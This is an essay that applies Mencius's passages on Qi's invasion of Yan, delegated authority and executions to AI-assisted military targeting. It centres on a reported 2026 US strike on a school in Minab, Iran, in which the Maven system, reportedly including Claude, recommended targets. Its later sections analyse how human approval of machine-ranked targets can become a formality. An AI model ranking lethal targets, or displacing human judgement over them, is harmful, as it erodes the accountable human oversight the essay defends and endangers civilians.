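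The test in 1B.10 is different because the king could apply it only by predicting how the people of Yan would feel under a government they had not yet experienced. The Chinese reads roughly, "If you take it and the people of Yan are pleased, then take it." The food they had brought to his army was poor evidence of how they would feel. Mencius thus let the king rely on a prediction when deciding whether to keep Yan. If he had also allowed this for starting a war, Tiwald's rule would fail, which is another reason to keep the two decisions separate.

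Yan also shows how quickly an invader can lose the people's welcome. Bell deals with this by requiring their support to last, but his condition can be read in two ways. Qi might have had authority when it entered Yan and forfeited it by its conduct, as a lawful judge forfeits his office by taking bribes. Or the later revolt might prove that Qi never had authority. Mencius's comparison with the chief judge favours the second conclusion, but on the ground that Qi had never held the office, whatever happened later.

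A strict requirement that support must last would also count against King Wu. When Yan revolted, King Xuan said he was ashamed to face Mencius. In 2B.9 the courtier Chen Jia tries to excuse him by citing the Duke of Zhou, King Wu's younger brother, whom Confucians revered as a sage. The duke had sent another brother, Guan Shu, to oversee the conquered people of Shang, and Guan Shu had used them to rebel. Only a few years earlier, on Mencius's account, these people had bowed to King Wu and brought his army food.

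Mencius says that the Duke of Zhou did not know what would happen, and that trusting an elder brother was a natural mistake. He adds that great men of old corrected their mistakes, while rulers now persist in theirs and make excuses for them. He does not conclude that the welcome had been false or that the Zhou had lost the right to rule. A revolt therefore does not invalidate a conqueror's claim if he responds to it well. King Xuan had already been told in 1B.11 how to correct his mistake, but he failed to do so.

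The example helps Mencius less than he suggests. The Duke of Zhou fought for three years to suppress the Shang revolt instead of giving the people of Shang their independence. King Xuan could have asked why he should not do the same in Yan.

### Five cases compared

The table shows how each view would judge whether an attacker had standing. The appointment column follows Tiwald in letting Heaven appoint someone directly, with the people's devotion as the sign. Some verdicts are inferences from the views, because not all of their supporters discuss these cases.

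| Case | Appointment from above | Good government at home | Rescue that people welcome | Conditions that rule out almost every real war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang against Ge | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, as an ideal |
| King Wu against Zhòu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an ideal |
| Qi before it attacked | No | No | Undecided | No |
| Qi after the looting | No | No | No | No |
| The coalition to rescue Yan | No | No | Probably | Only to defend Yan |

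Tang's war against Ge is hard for two of the views to explain, although Mencius treats it as a model. In 3B.5 (Chinese Text Project numbering), nobody commissions Tang to punish his neighbour. Heaven might have appointed him directly, but the devotion that Tiwald requires as evidence appears only later. In 1B.11 the world comes to trust Tang once he has begun his campaigns with Ge. If a ruler needs foreigners' devotion before his first expedition but can earn it only through that expedition, he can never begin. Tiwald could reply that Tang had probably already won his neighbours' love by governing Bo well, though Mencius does not say so.

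The verdict on Tang's war against Ge is also doubtful for those who rely on the people's welcome, because the story doesn't mention the people of Ge welcoming him and the war was closer to defence than to rescue. Those who rely on good government can approve of the war, since Tang sent his neighbour animals and labour before he sent soldiers. Sceptics can approve of it too, but only as a story about how much a ruler should try before he fights.

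The views differ less on King Wu. Anyone who required a commission from a living superior would have to condemn him, so in the table Heaven can appoint someone directly. Goldin calls 1B.8 a tense passage because Mencius has to balance Heaven's Mandate against the presumption that killing a ruler is wrong. The sceptics whom Kim answers also approve of Wu but, unlike everyone else, do not think this permits later kings to imitate him.

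Only the rescue view leaves Qi's right to invade undecided before the attack. Supporters of appointment can reject Qi because King Xuan had neither a superior's order nor the devotion of Yan's people. Supporters of the second view can reject him for his harsh government at home, and sceptics would expect no king of his time to qualify. But people in Yan were suffering in a civil war and might welcome a rescuer. If King Xuan needed their welcome before he could march, he could hardly get it, since they mostly show it when an army arrives. If he could march in the hope of a welcome, his right to invade depended on something that had not happened yet. Bell's requirement that the ruler have some claim to the world's support would help, because it concerns his reputation before the war, and Qi would probably not meet it.

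On all four views, Qi was in the wrong after the looting, but they differ on when the wrong began. If the welcome had given Qi standing, the wrong began when its soldiers turned on the people, and until then they had been fighting a rightful war. If Qi never had standing, the whole fifty-day campaign was wrong, including the killing of any soldiers who resisted it. King Xuan would then be responsible for the invasion as well as for the conduct of his troops.

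The coalition is the hardest case, partly because its purpose is unclear. At the start of 1B.11 the lords are planning to rescue Yan (*jiu* 救), but King Xuan says that they are planning to attack him (*fa*). On the appointment view, the lords had no standing to punish Qi, since they were Qi's equals and no source mentions an order from the Zhou king. They would also fail the test of good government, since Mencius says in 1A.6 that every ruler of the day had a taste for killing. He also tells King Xuan that the other states had long feared Qi's strength, which suggests that they were not acting only from compassion.

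Supporters of rescue would probably approve, because the people of Yan rose against the occupation and were likely to welcome help, though no surviving account describes them asking for it. Sceptics could accept a campaign that only drove Qi out, since Mencius allowed the duke of Teng to defend his walls, and helping a neighbour defend itself is not very different. They would object if the lords went on to punish Qi or divide its land.

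Mencius does not say whether the lords were right. He treats their plans as a danger that King Xuan had brought on himself and could still avert by freeing his captives and leaving. If the coalition had expelled Qi's army, let the people of Yan choose a king, and gone home, it would have done much of what Mencius asked Qi to do. But its members had their own interests in Yan. In one of Sima Qian's accounts, Qi's rival Zhao chose the next king.

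## What Mencius lets an appointed person hand on to others

The only offence Mencius mentioned to Shen Tong was the transfer of Yan from Zikuai to Zizhi. Mencius's reasons for condemning it imply a rule about what people may do with power that someone else gave them. In other passages he considers how far such people may rely on subordinates, advisers and relatives, and who is to blame when the people they rely on fail.

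### Why Zikuai could not give Yan away

In his comparison with Shen Tong's salary and rank, Mencius faults both the giver and the receiver, since either could have stopped the transfer by refusing. Zhu Xi applies this to Yan in a comment translated in Van Norden's *Mengzi With Selections from Traditional Commentaries* (2008). He reasons that a lord received his land and people from the Son of Heaven and through his ancestors, so if he gives them away privately, "the giver and the receiver are both guilty".

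This supports the rule that someone who holds authority by appointment cannot give it away without the appointer's consent. Mencius applies the rule directly to a state and a salaried post, and sees no difference between them. Extending it to every appointed office is a small inference. Under the extended rule, if a chief judge privately gave his post to a friend, the friend would have no more right to execute a murderer than any passer-by.

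The king's consent would change the case, because the officer would then hold the post from the king rather than from Shen Tong. In 5A.5 even the Son of Heaven can only recommend a successor to Heaven. The comparison with Shen Tong implies that Zikuai could have abdicated properly with a superior's approval, though Mencius never says so.

The rule is hard to apply to inheritance. The kings of Mencius's day left their states to their sons without asking the Zhou king, and if that made the transfers void, hardly any of them had a valid title. Zhu Xi's mention of ancestors suggests an answer. The lords had received their lands as hereditary grants, so a father who left his state to his heir was following the terms of the grant, while Zikuai broke them by passing over the crown prince for a minister. Mencius doesn't make this argument, and it supports the claim of Yan's old ruling house much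 better than that of the kings of Qi, whose ancestors had taken their state from another family.

Van Norden thinks Zikuai probably meant his abdication as a show of humility and had arranged to take the throne back at once, but Zizhi seized the opportunity. If so, Zikuai never intended to give up Yan. Mencius's objection would still apply, because it is that Zikuai acted without a superior's consent.

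### Giving up an office and using subordinates within it

People in office may still rely on others. In 1B.9 Mencius tells King Xuan that he would have his master builder find the timber for a great house and would leave a rough piece of jade to a jade carver. Yet when people who have studied government since their youth come to the king, he tells them to put aside what they have learned and follow him. Mencius wanted the king to hand over more, at least to the right people. In 2B.2 he says that Tang first learned from Yi Yin and then made him his minister, and so became sovereign without difficulty.

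Whether an appointed person may hand on work depends on whether he keeps the office. Sima Qian's chapter on Yan describes Zikuai giving up his office in stages. He first entrusted the government to Zizhi. Someone then pointed out that the officials were all the crown prince's men, so Zizhi governed only in name. Zikuai collected the seals of every official above a certain salary and gave them to Zizhi, who took the ruler's seat while Zikuai became a subject. Zikuai could probably have taken the government back with an order after the first step, but by the end he had no officials left to carry one out.

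Mencius mentions none of these stages, and he might have objected to the first as well. But he compares the offence to giving away salary and rank, which resembles the last stage much more than the first. A minister who sends a clerk on an errand keeps his salary and rank, and the king still knows whom to dismiss.

People who held authority also had to account for it. In 1B.4 Mencius quotes Yanzi, an earlier minister of Qi, as saying that the lords used to come to the Son of Heaven's court to report on their duties. A lord who delegated work to ministers could still make this report. Zikuai could not after he gave Yan to Zizhi, because he no longer held power there, and Zizhi could not because he had never been appointed to rule it.

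### The judge and his officers

The clearest example of an official with subordinates is the chief judge in 1B.6, whom King Xuan would dismiss for failing to control his officers. Before raising this case, Mencius asks the king about a minister who leaves his wife and children with a friend, travels to Chu, and returns to find them cold and hungry. The king says the minister should drop the friend.

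Translators disagree about whom the judge has failed to control. Legge, whose version is on the Chinese Text Project, has "the officers under him", and Eno has "his men". Van Norden has "the nobles", which would make the passage about public order rather than subordinates. The Chinese word is *shi* 士, which can mean officers, soldiers or gentlemen. It is also the first half of the judge's title, *shishi* 士師, so Mencius is asking about a master of the *shi* who cannot manage the *shi*. Zhu Xi supports Legge's reading in his commentary, where he explains that the chief judge was responsible for controlling all the district judges under him.

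On this reading, the judge loses his post because he cannot control his officers. Mencius does not suggest that he ordered, profited from or even knew about their misconduct. The passage directly supports holding a superior responsible for controlling his subordinates, with his office at stake. Because the king proposes only to dismiss the judge, it does not support treating a superior as guilty of everything his subordinates do. Mencius also does not say that a judge should refuse officers he cannot control, though a judge who wanted to keep his post would have good reason to.

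The minister drops the friend and the king dismisses the judge, so in both cases the person who gave the responsibility also takes it away. Mencius finally asks about a badly governed state, leaving King Xuan to work out who could remove him, and the king changes the subject. Zhu Xi comments that the king was so reluctant to blame himself that he was plainly not worth working with.

### The herdsman and the governor

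In 2B.4 Mencius asks Kong Juxin, a governor who blames his superior, what he would do with a spearman who left his place in the ranks three times in one day. Kong Juxin, who governs Pinglu, says he would not wait for the third time. Mencius holds him to the same standard, replying that the governor, whose people have been starving, has left his own place many times.

Zhu Xi reads the governor's answer that he had no power to act as an attempt to blame the king. The blame may well have been partly fair, since a governor might have needed royal permission to open the granaries. In the herdsman comparison that follows, Zhu Xi takes returning the animals to their owner to stand for resigning, meaning that if the governor could not act on his own authority, he should have given up his post.

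Mencius gives the herdsman two proper courses, finding pasture or returning the herd to its owner. He does not mention handing it to another herdsman, but we can infer little from this omission. He wanted the governor to stop making excuses, and a herdsman could obviously send a boy ahead to look for grass. Giving the whole herd to a stranger and walking away would be different, because it would repeat Zikuai's offence, but this conclusion rests on 2B.8 rather than on the herdsman passage.

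Mencius later told King Xuan that he knew five of the king's governors and that only Kong Juxin recognised his own fault. He repeated his conversation with Kong, and the king replied that the fault was his own. Mencius accepted both confessions. The governor was at fault for staying at his post while his people starved, and the king was at fault for how his state treated them. In this case at least, neither man's place in the chain of command reduced the other's guilt.

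The king gave up very little by confessing. Chen Yang, a later scholar whose comment Van Norden includes, admired Mencius for using one speech to make both the ruler and his official see their faults. Chen also asked why Qi never became a good state, and suggested that its rulers enjoyed Mencius's teaching without reforming.

### Who must look before an execution

Mencius is strictest about what a ruler may leave to others when a man's life is at stake. His rule about executions in 1B.7 comes at the end of a conversation about appointments. King Xuan's ministers keep disappearing from court, and he asks how he could have known that they lacked ability. Mencius gives the same procedure for employing, dismissing or executing a man, and in each case the last step is for the ruler to investigate for himself.

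Zhu Xi explains why a ruler can never rely on other people's opinions alone when employing someone. His attendants are unreliable. His high officers are usually trustworthy, but self-interest may cloud their judgment. The people as a whole are impartial, but they may like a man merely because he shares their customs. The ruler therefore has to see for himself.

Commenting on the executions, Zhu Xi writes that appointments and punishments both belong to Heaven and that a ruler may not treat either as a private matter. His word for "private" is *si*, which Mencius uses in 2B.8 for the illicit gift of salary and rank. For Zhu Xi, a ruler who executes a man to please a favourite commits much the same kind of wrong as one who gives away an office. This connection is Zhu Xi's own, made some fifteen centuries after Mencius. Van Norden leaves the comment out, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical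 Reviews notes that his selection is far from a complete translation of the commentary.

Mencius requires the ruler only to examine the case, not to carry out the execution. In 2B.8 the chief judge may carry it out, and he presumably could have delegated the killing to officers under him.

The two passages don't make clear who decides that an ordinary murderer should die. King Xuan may have examined only cases involving ministers, the subject of the rest of 1B.7, and left the others to the judge. If so, the judge's duty to examine each case himself is an inference, because Mencius states that duty only for a ruler. But the inference is strong, since a judge who executed people on the word of his officers would be doing what Mencius tells the king not to do.

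This seems to conflict with the advice about the jade carver. If the king should defer to a craftsman about jade, perhaps he should also defer to experienced officials about crime. Mencius does not discuss why the cases differ, but Zhu Xi's worry about self-interest suggests an explanation. A courtier may have his own reasons for wanting a rival dead, whereas a jade carver rarely gains by spoiling the stone.

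A ruler may not overrule his appointed judge at will. In 7A.35 a disciple asks what would happen if Shun were Son of Heaven, Gao Yao were his judge, and Shun's father killed a man. Mencius says that Gao Yao would simply arrest the father. Shun could not forbid it, because Gao Yao had received the law he was enforcing. Zhu Xi adds that not even the Son of Heaven's command could set this law aside. Mencius thinks Shun would abandon the throne like a worn-out sandal and secretly carry his father to the edge of the sea, rather than use his office to protect him.

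### The Duke of Zhou's mistake

The courtier Chen Jia tried to relieve King Xuan's shame over the revolt in Yan by citing the Duke of Zhou, who had appointed his brother Guan Shu to office and then seen him lead the conquered people of Shang in a rebellion. Chen Jia argued that the duke was not humane if he had foreseen the rebellion when he made the appointment, and not wise if he hadn't. Since even a sage had fallen short in one of these ways, Chen Jia concluded, nobody could expect more of King Xuan.

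Mencius answered that the duke had not known, and that trusting an elder brother was a natural mistake. In notes that Chung Hwa Book reprints, Legge takes Mencius to mean that brothers should not suspect each other, and that "it is better to be deceived than to impute evil". Zhu Xi thinks the mistake was partly unavoidable. He quotes the earlier scholar You Zuo, who pointed out that Guan Shu had shown no wickedness yet and asked how the duke could have borne to look for it and cast his brother off.

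Chen Jia assumed that a wise man would always foresee betrayal. Mencius allows that an appointer can have good reason to trust someone and turn out to be wrong. But he still calls the appointment an error and attributes it to the duke, so he does not think good faith frees an appointer from all responsibility for what his deputy does.

Both men simplify the history. According to Legge's notes, King Wu, not the duke, had set Guan Shu and another brother to watch the heir of the fallen dynasty, and the two rebelled only after Wu's death. Eno explains that some of the brothers saw the duke's regency for Wu's young son as a grab for power. If both accounts are right, the duke did not choose Guan Shu, and his regency helped provoke the revolt. Mencius does not consider the possibility that the duke's error was to leave an overseer in place after the situation had changed.

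Mencius's defence of the duke also depends heavily on the bond between brothers. In 1B.7 he tells King Xuan to be especially careful when promoting strangers over relatives, so the duke may have seen little need to investigate a member of his own family. The people whom Guan Shu drew into a war suffered as a result.

Mencius was more careful about a brother whose character was already known. In 5A.3 his disciple Wan Zhang asks why Shun gave a domain to his brother Xiang, who had repeatedly tried to kill him, and what the people there had done to deserve such a ruler. Mencius answers that Xiang had no power over them. Shun sent officers to govern the domain, collect its taxes and pass the revenue to Xiang. In the comment that Zhu Xi quotes, You Zuo observes that Xiang's wickedness was already obvious while Guan Shu's was not. The examples suggest that how much power an appointer may hand on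 depends on what he knows about the recipient, though Mencius never states this as a principle.

He does say that people should correct their mistakes instead of making excuses for them. He compares the errors of the gentlemen of old to eclipses of the sun and moon. Everyone saw them, and everyone looked up again once they had passed. Mencius does not describe how the duke corrected his own error, but Legge's notes record that he put Guan Shu to death and banished the other brother. Eno adds that the duke gave up the regency and left the capital when his nephew came of age.

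Zhu Xi thinks Mencius was mainly rebuking Chen Jia, who should have encouraged the king to reform but instead taught him to gloss over his faults. Lin Zhiji, another scholar in Van Norden's selection, regrets that the king's shame was wasted. Mencius believed such feelings were the beginning of righteousness, and a better minister could have helped the king develop his.

Chen Jia's comparison was also poor. Guan Shu had betrayed the duke, but nobody had betrayed King Xuan, who had decided for himself to keep Yan. Like the duke, the king may not have known at first what the people he had sent were doing. But Zhu Xi recommends reading 1B.11 before 2B.9, and in that order Mencius had already told the king what his army was doing in Yan and how to put it right, so the king could no longer claim ignorance.

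## What this asks of those who let machines choose targets

A chief judge in Mencius's day had officers under him, and a commander today may also have software that finds his targets. Mencius wrote only about human deputies, so applying his argument to such software is an inference. How well that inference holds depends on what the software does and what people still decide.

### Proposing a target and selecting one

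A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone making that decision. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can still override.

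In practice it can be hard to say how much control a person has. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a certain area. A commander can switch it off, which makes it look supervised, but the entry classes it as autonomous because nobody chooses the individual targets. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, may also allow human control, but no operator can react as fast as they do.

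The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, still treats it as the governing guidance. The directive requires commanders and operators of such weapons to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. It covers weapons, not software that only suggests what to attack. Defense One (2026) reports that US policy on targeting in general still requires humans to select every target.

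Ellis (2026), in *Silver Tongued*, compared fifteen Chinese documents for international readers with sixteen for domestic ones, and found that China presents itself abroad as committed to regulating autonomous weapons while keeping the freedom to govern them at home on its own terms. Ellis considers this a deliberate hedge. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China described unacceptable weapons by five features, including the absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. A weapon that can be switched off might therefore fall outside that description, even with little or no human supervision.

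Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2023 its members instructed a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. Consensus gives every government a veto, and *Warfare* notes that Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea were not among the early supporters of a ban. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that select people as targets. In late 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force, so only the general law of war applied to them.

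A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems, and the United States used one of those in Iran.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Anthropic's Claude model was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

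That day a strike destroyed much of a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reports that Iranian officials put the dead at at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Other counts differ somewhat.

Reports based mostly on unnamed officials broadly agree on how the building became a target. It had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base, and Defense One reports that it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, still produced the building's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but The Decoder reports that others missed the note and that the military's systems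 did not share information with one another.

Three sources told CNN that officials also ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A later CNN article, carried by Egypt Independent, says senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings, including the strike on the school, for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

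Reports disagree about how much the software contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the early speculation about AI as wrong. Bloomberg's later investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), gives Maven a larger role. It reports that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. The accounts could both be true if people left a false record uncorrected and the software then passed it on to other people as a recommendation.

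Sources also disagree about whether the strike was an accident. Yeung's sources say that US forces hit the school by mistake while attacking the base next door. A UN fact-finding mission rejected that explanation and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but a State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible. One person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. If that is right, the planners targeted the building deliberately but did not know it was a school.

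US officials maintain that people made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped to pick targets but that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. In October, the retired general David Petraeus gave his own assessment that a person had made the final call. By 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes. Without those findings, the public cannot tell which officer approved the strike or what that officer reviewed beforehand.

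### What a target list leaves open

A list of targets addresses at most the question of liability, which is what Shen Tong raised when he asked whether Yan might be attacked. In Minab the list was wrong even about that. Even if the building had still been a barracks, listing it would not have made anyone the right person to order its destruction, just as correctly reporting a murderer does not make someone a judge. Better sensors and models can improve judgments about liability, but they don't give anyone the standing to order an attack.

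A state needs standing to wage war, and an officer who orders a strike needs authority within that state. Bain's summary of the Western just war tradition similarly lists a "competent authority" among the conditions for going to war, and places responsibility for particular actions under the rules for fighting it. Most public argument about AI and targeting is about whether a human approved the strike, which concerns the officer's authority. Qi's invasion shows that the state's standing matters too, because King Xuan would have had no right to attack Yan even if he had personally examined every target there.

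The condition about Heaven's officer applies to punitive wars, however. Mencius let the duke of Teng defend his walls without asking whether Heaven had appointed him. On Mencius's account, a state under attack needs no special standing to fight back, though its officers still need authority for what they do to defend it.

The people who supply target lists are in much the same position as Mencius was when Shen Tong came to see him. They know who is asking and roughly what the answer is for. Wang Chong thought Mencius should have stated the missing condition at once, and a supplier can do so in a contract. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits the company wanted to place on military use of its models. Whatever the merits of those limits, Wang Chong's criticism supports setting them before the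 customer acts. But a supplier's conditions cannot give a customer the standing to attack, and the customer may break them.

### What the four views would require

On the first view, authority must pass from person to person without a gap, and someone must be able to take it back at each stage. Software cannot be part of that line because nobody can appoint it to an office in Mencius's sense. Switching it off also differs from dismissing a judge, because software loses nothing and answers to nobody. A commander may use it as he would use a clerk's report, but every strike needs a person who could have refused and who can lose his post over the result.

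An official hierarchy does not guarantee this, because a superior cannot dismiss the right person without finding out what happened. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that within a week, damage assessments pointed to US responsibility for the strike on the school, but leaders delayed ordering the standard review of the intelligence behind it for months. In July 2026 Senator Tim Kaine asked the Defense Secretary what formal procedures existed for analysts to report doubts about a target and for reviewing the target afterward. Kaine (2026) also asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. King Xuan would have needed to ask questions like these before dismissing a judge who could not control his officers.

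Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts Minab in a series with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Mencius accepted that the Duke of Zhou could make an honest mistake about his brother, but he expected men in authority to correct their errors. A third mistake of a similar kind is harder to excuse, and the people who run the institution share the blame for it with whoever approved the last target.

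Supporters of the second view would ask whether the ruler is fit to judge. Some of his policies are easier to inspect than his private character. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Whether a government pays people to look for civilians near its targets is the sort of outward sign Mencius used when he asked about taxes and border duties.

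The story of King Xuan's ox suggests another reason for caution. When the king spared the ox from sacrifice, he told his servants to use a sheep instead, and Mencius explained in 1A.7 that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. Mencius counted this in the king's favour. But a commander who sees only coordinates and a ranking on a target list is in the same position as the king was with the sheep, and even a humane commander may feel nothing that would make him stop and ask. Live video alone does not solve this, since people can watch a building without learning who is inside.

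The third view gives most weight to the people who live under the attack. Their opinion is especially hard to discover in an air campaign, because there are no arriving troops for them to welcome with rice and congee. Surveys of other populations can't substitute for that opinion. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether the system was lethal and how much people controlled it. Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country. The survey is good evidence of what those publics will tolerate from their own forces, but it did not include Iran.

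A government that claimed to be rescuing people would need evidence from those people, gathered by someone other than its own officers. This evidence could include whether they fled towards its forces or away from them, and whether their attitude changed after particular strikes. The government would also have to stop if the people turned against it. Software might help to collect the evidence, but it wouldn't prevent a ruler who wants to be welcomed from misreading it.

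On the fourth view, the proper response is usually refusal. In 7B.4 Mencius asked why a humane ruler would need to fight at all, and a campaign that needs a thousand targets on its first day fails that test for a punitive expedition. Sceptics would also worry that quick targeting makes war more tempting to rulers. In 4A.14 Mencius wanted the heaviest punishment for experts in war who served inhumane rulers, and an engineer who speeds up such a ruler's attacks does similar work. The refusal need not extend to defence, since interceptors that stop incoming rockets are closer to the walls and moats that Mencius recommended to Teng.

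### From a database entry to a missile

Mencius 1B.7 has the most useful rule for judging a human approval. A ruler must look into a case himself before he has a man executed, whatever his attendants, officers and people say. This example is invented, though several details resemble the reports about Minab. A military database lists a building beside an enemy base as a barracks. The entry is ten years old, and the building has since become a clinic.

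1. Software combines the entry with other data and ranks the building among several hundred possible targets. It attaches an alert that nobody has checked the entry recently. No person has approved anything yet, and the ranking has about the same weight as the opinion of the king's attendants.
2. A staff officer confirms that the coordinates match the building and passes it on. This approval is a formality, because the officer has checked where the building is and not what it is.
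3. An analyst reads the alert, asks for a new image and sees families queuing at the door. The analyst has done what 1B.7 asks. If this finding takes the building off the list, the process has worked. If the analyst can only add a note that others may overlook, the looking has been useless.
4. Planners copy the target into the war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for particular units. Everyone assumes that somebody else has verified it. All the high officers now agree, which Mencius thought was still no reason to kill anyone.
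5. The commander approves the strike.
6. A crew launches the missile. Like the judge's officers, they need a valid order, and they usually have little chance to examine the case again.

The fifth step satisfies 1B.7 if the commander sees the evidence and its age, deals with the alert, is free to say no, and concludes from the evidence that the building is a military target. It is a formality if he approves the whole list together, relies on the ranking because the software has usually been right, or overrides the alert to save time. The signature looks the same in either case. Devitt quotes a similar standard from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wants the person verifying a target to have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and to be accountable for the decision. Jungherr and colleagues likewise distinguish a person who is formally "in the loop" from one who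 can understand the system, intervene and bear responsibility.

A commander who had to approve a thousand targets in twenty-four hours would have less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleep. Twenty reviewers sharing the targets and working around the clock would have nearly half an hour for each. Mencius stated the duty to investigate only for a ruler, but it is reasonable to extend it to officers whom the ruler has properly appointed to decide, such as the chief judge. Adding reviewers is therefore a legitimate way to make time for investigation, provided each can actually stop a strike.

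But speed on the day was only part of the problem in Minab. The fence around the school went up about a decade before the war, so the Pentagon had years to examine the building without pressure from the enemy. Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven moves the targeting process faster than people can validate its steps. That may be so, but a slower first day would have helped only if somebody had used the time to check the building.

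With an autonomous weapon, the commander would approve an area, a period of time and a description of what to attack before the launch, and nobody would examine the particular target. Devitt proposes to make such approvals more responsible by adapting the directives patients write about their care in case they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander would learn how the system behaves by working with it in simulations and trials, then write an "advance control directive" setting out what it may do.

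Approving a description of targets in advance is much better than switching on a weapon that nobody has studied. It works well for incoming missiles, since there is no question of a missile's guilt or innocence. It does not satisfy *Mencius* 1B.7 when the target is a person. A king who approved the execution of anyone fitting a description would not have found that each man killed deserved to die, however carefully he had written the description. The rule in 1B.7 therefore comes close to the Red Cross's proposal, although Mencius reached it by thinking about courtiers who wanted rivals dead.

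### Wars, single strikes and instruments

Mencius's remarks on Yan alone cannot settle who should approve a missile strike. They concern who may attack a state, and no passage requires a Heaven-appointed officer to approve each shot in a war. But Mencius explained the authority to attack a state by comparing it to the authority to execute one man, and the rules about judges and executions apply to single killings.

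Those rules still fit war imperfectly. A murderer is executed for what he has done, but soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, even if they have done nothing wrong. No army could investigate each opponent's character, and Mencius did not ask King Wu to. A narrower duty carries over: whoever orders a strike must find out whether the people in the building are people he may attack at all. Most of the dead in Minab were children in a school, and a better answer to that question would have saved them.

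Someone might also reply that a machine is only an instrument, so the commander who uses it is the officer and no authority has been transferred. *Warfare* takes this view of present weapons, regarding them as operators' tools even if the operator now turns on a device instead of pulling a trigger. It allows that blaming a person might seem unfair when the device does something unpredictable.

Mencius would have agreed that a killer cannot blame his weapon. In 1A.3 he tells King Hui of Liang that a ruler who blames the bad harvest when his people starve is like a man who stabs someone and then says, in Legge's translation, "It was not I; it was the weapon." The objection therefore makes the commander's duty heavier, because if Maven is an instrument, the officer who approved the school as a target chose it and cannot blame the recommendation.

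The comparison also shows that the objection weakens when a machine picks the victim. A man with a knife chooses whom to stab, but the user of such a machine may have handed that choice over. If he has already chosen the target himself, the machine is an instrument and his own authority may be enough. Otherwise, the machine does the work of a subordinate official without holding an office. The commander is still to blame for what follows, but his blame does not show that anyone with authority decided on the strike beforehand.

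### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

The most serious objection to requiring a human decision is that software may spare innocent people. Human soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and people left the Minab school on a target list for years. If a machine would kill fewer children, insisting on a human decision may get people killed for the sake of a principle.

In Pentagon figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Those figures are at least two years old and AI has improved very quickly since, so they are a poor guide to what such systems can do now. It is safer to assume that software will match or surpass human analysts at many of these tasks, if it has not already.

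Semafor raises the possibility that deaths will rise even if automation lowers the error rate, because a military can then carry out many more strikes. Suppose people choosing targets by hand attack a hundred and are wrong about two. If software halves the error rate but lets them attack a thousand, wrongful strikes rise from two to ten. Whether the software reduces wrongful strikes therefore depends on how the commander uses the time it saves.

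Accuracy matters greatly to liability, and nothing in Mencius justifies ignoring a reliable source of evidence. He told King Xuan to leave jade to the jade carver. A commander who refused to use a better way of recognising schools would be at fault, like a judge who refused to hear a good witness. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Mencius's principles support using AI this way, so long as staff do not come to trust the checking software as some of them trusted the targeting software.

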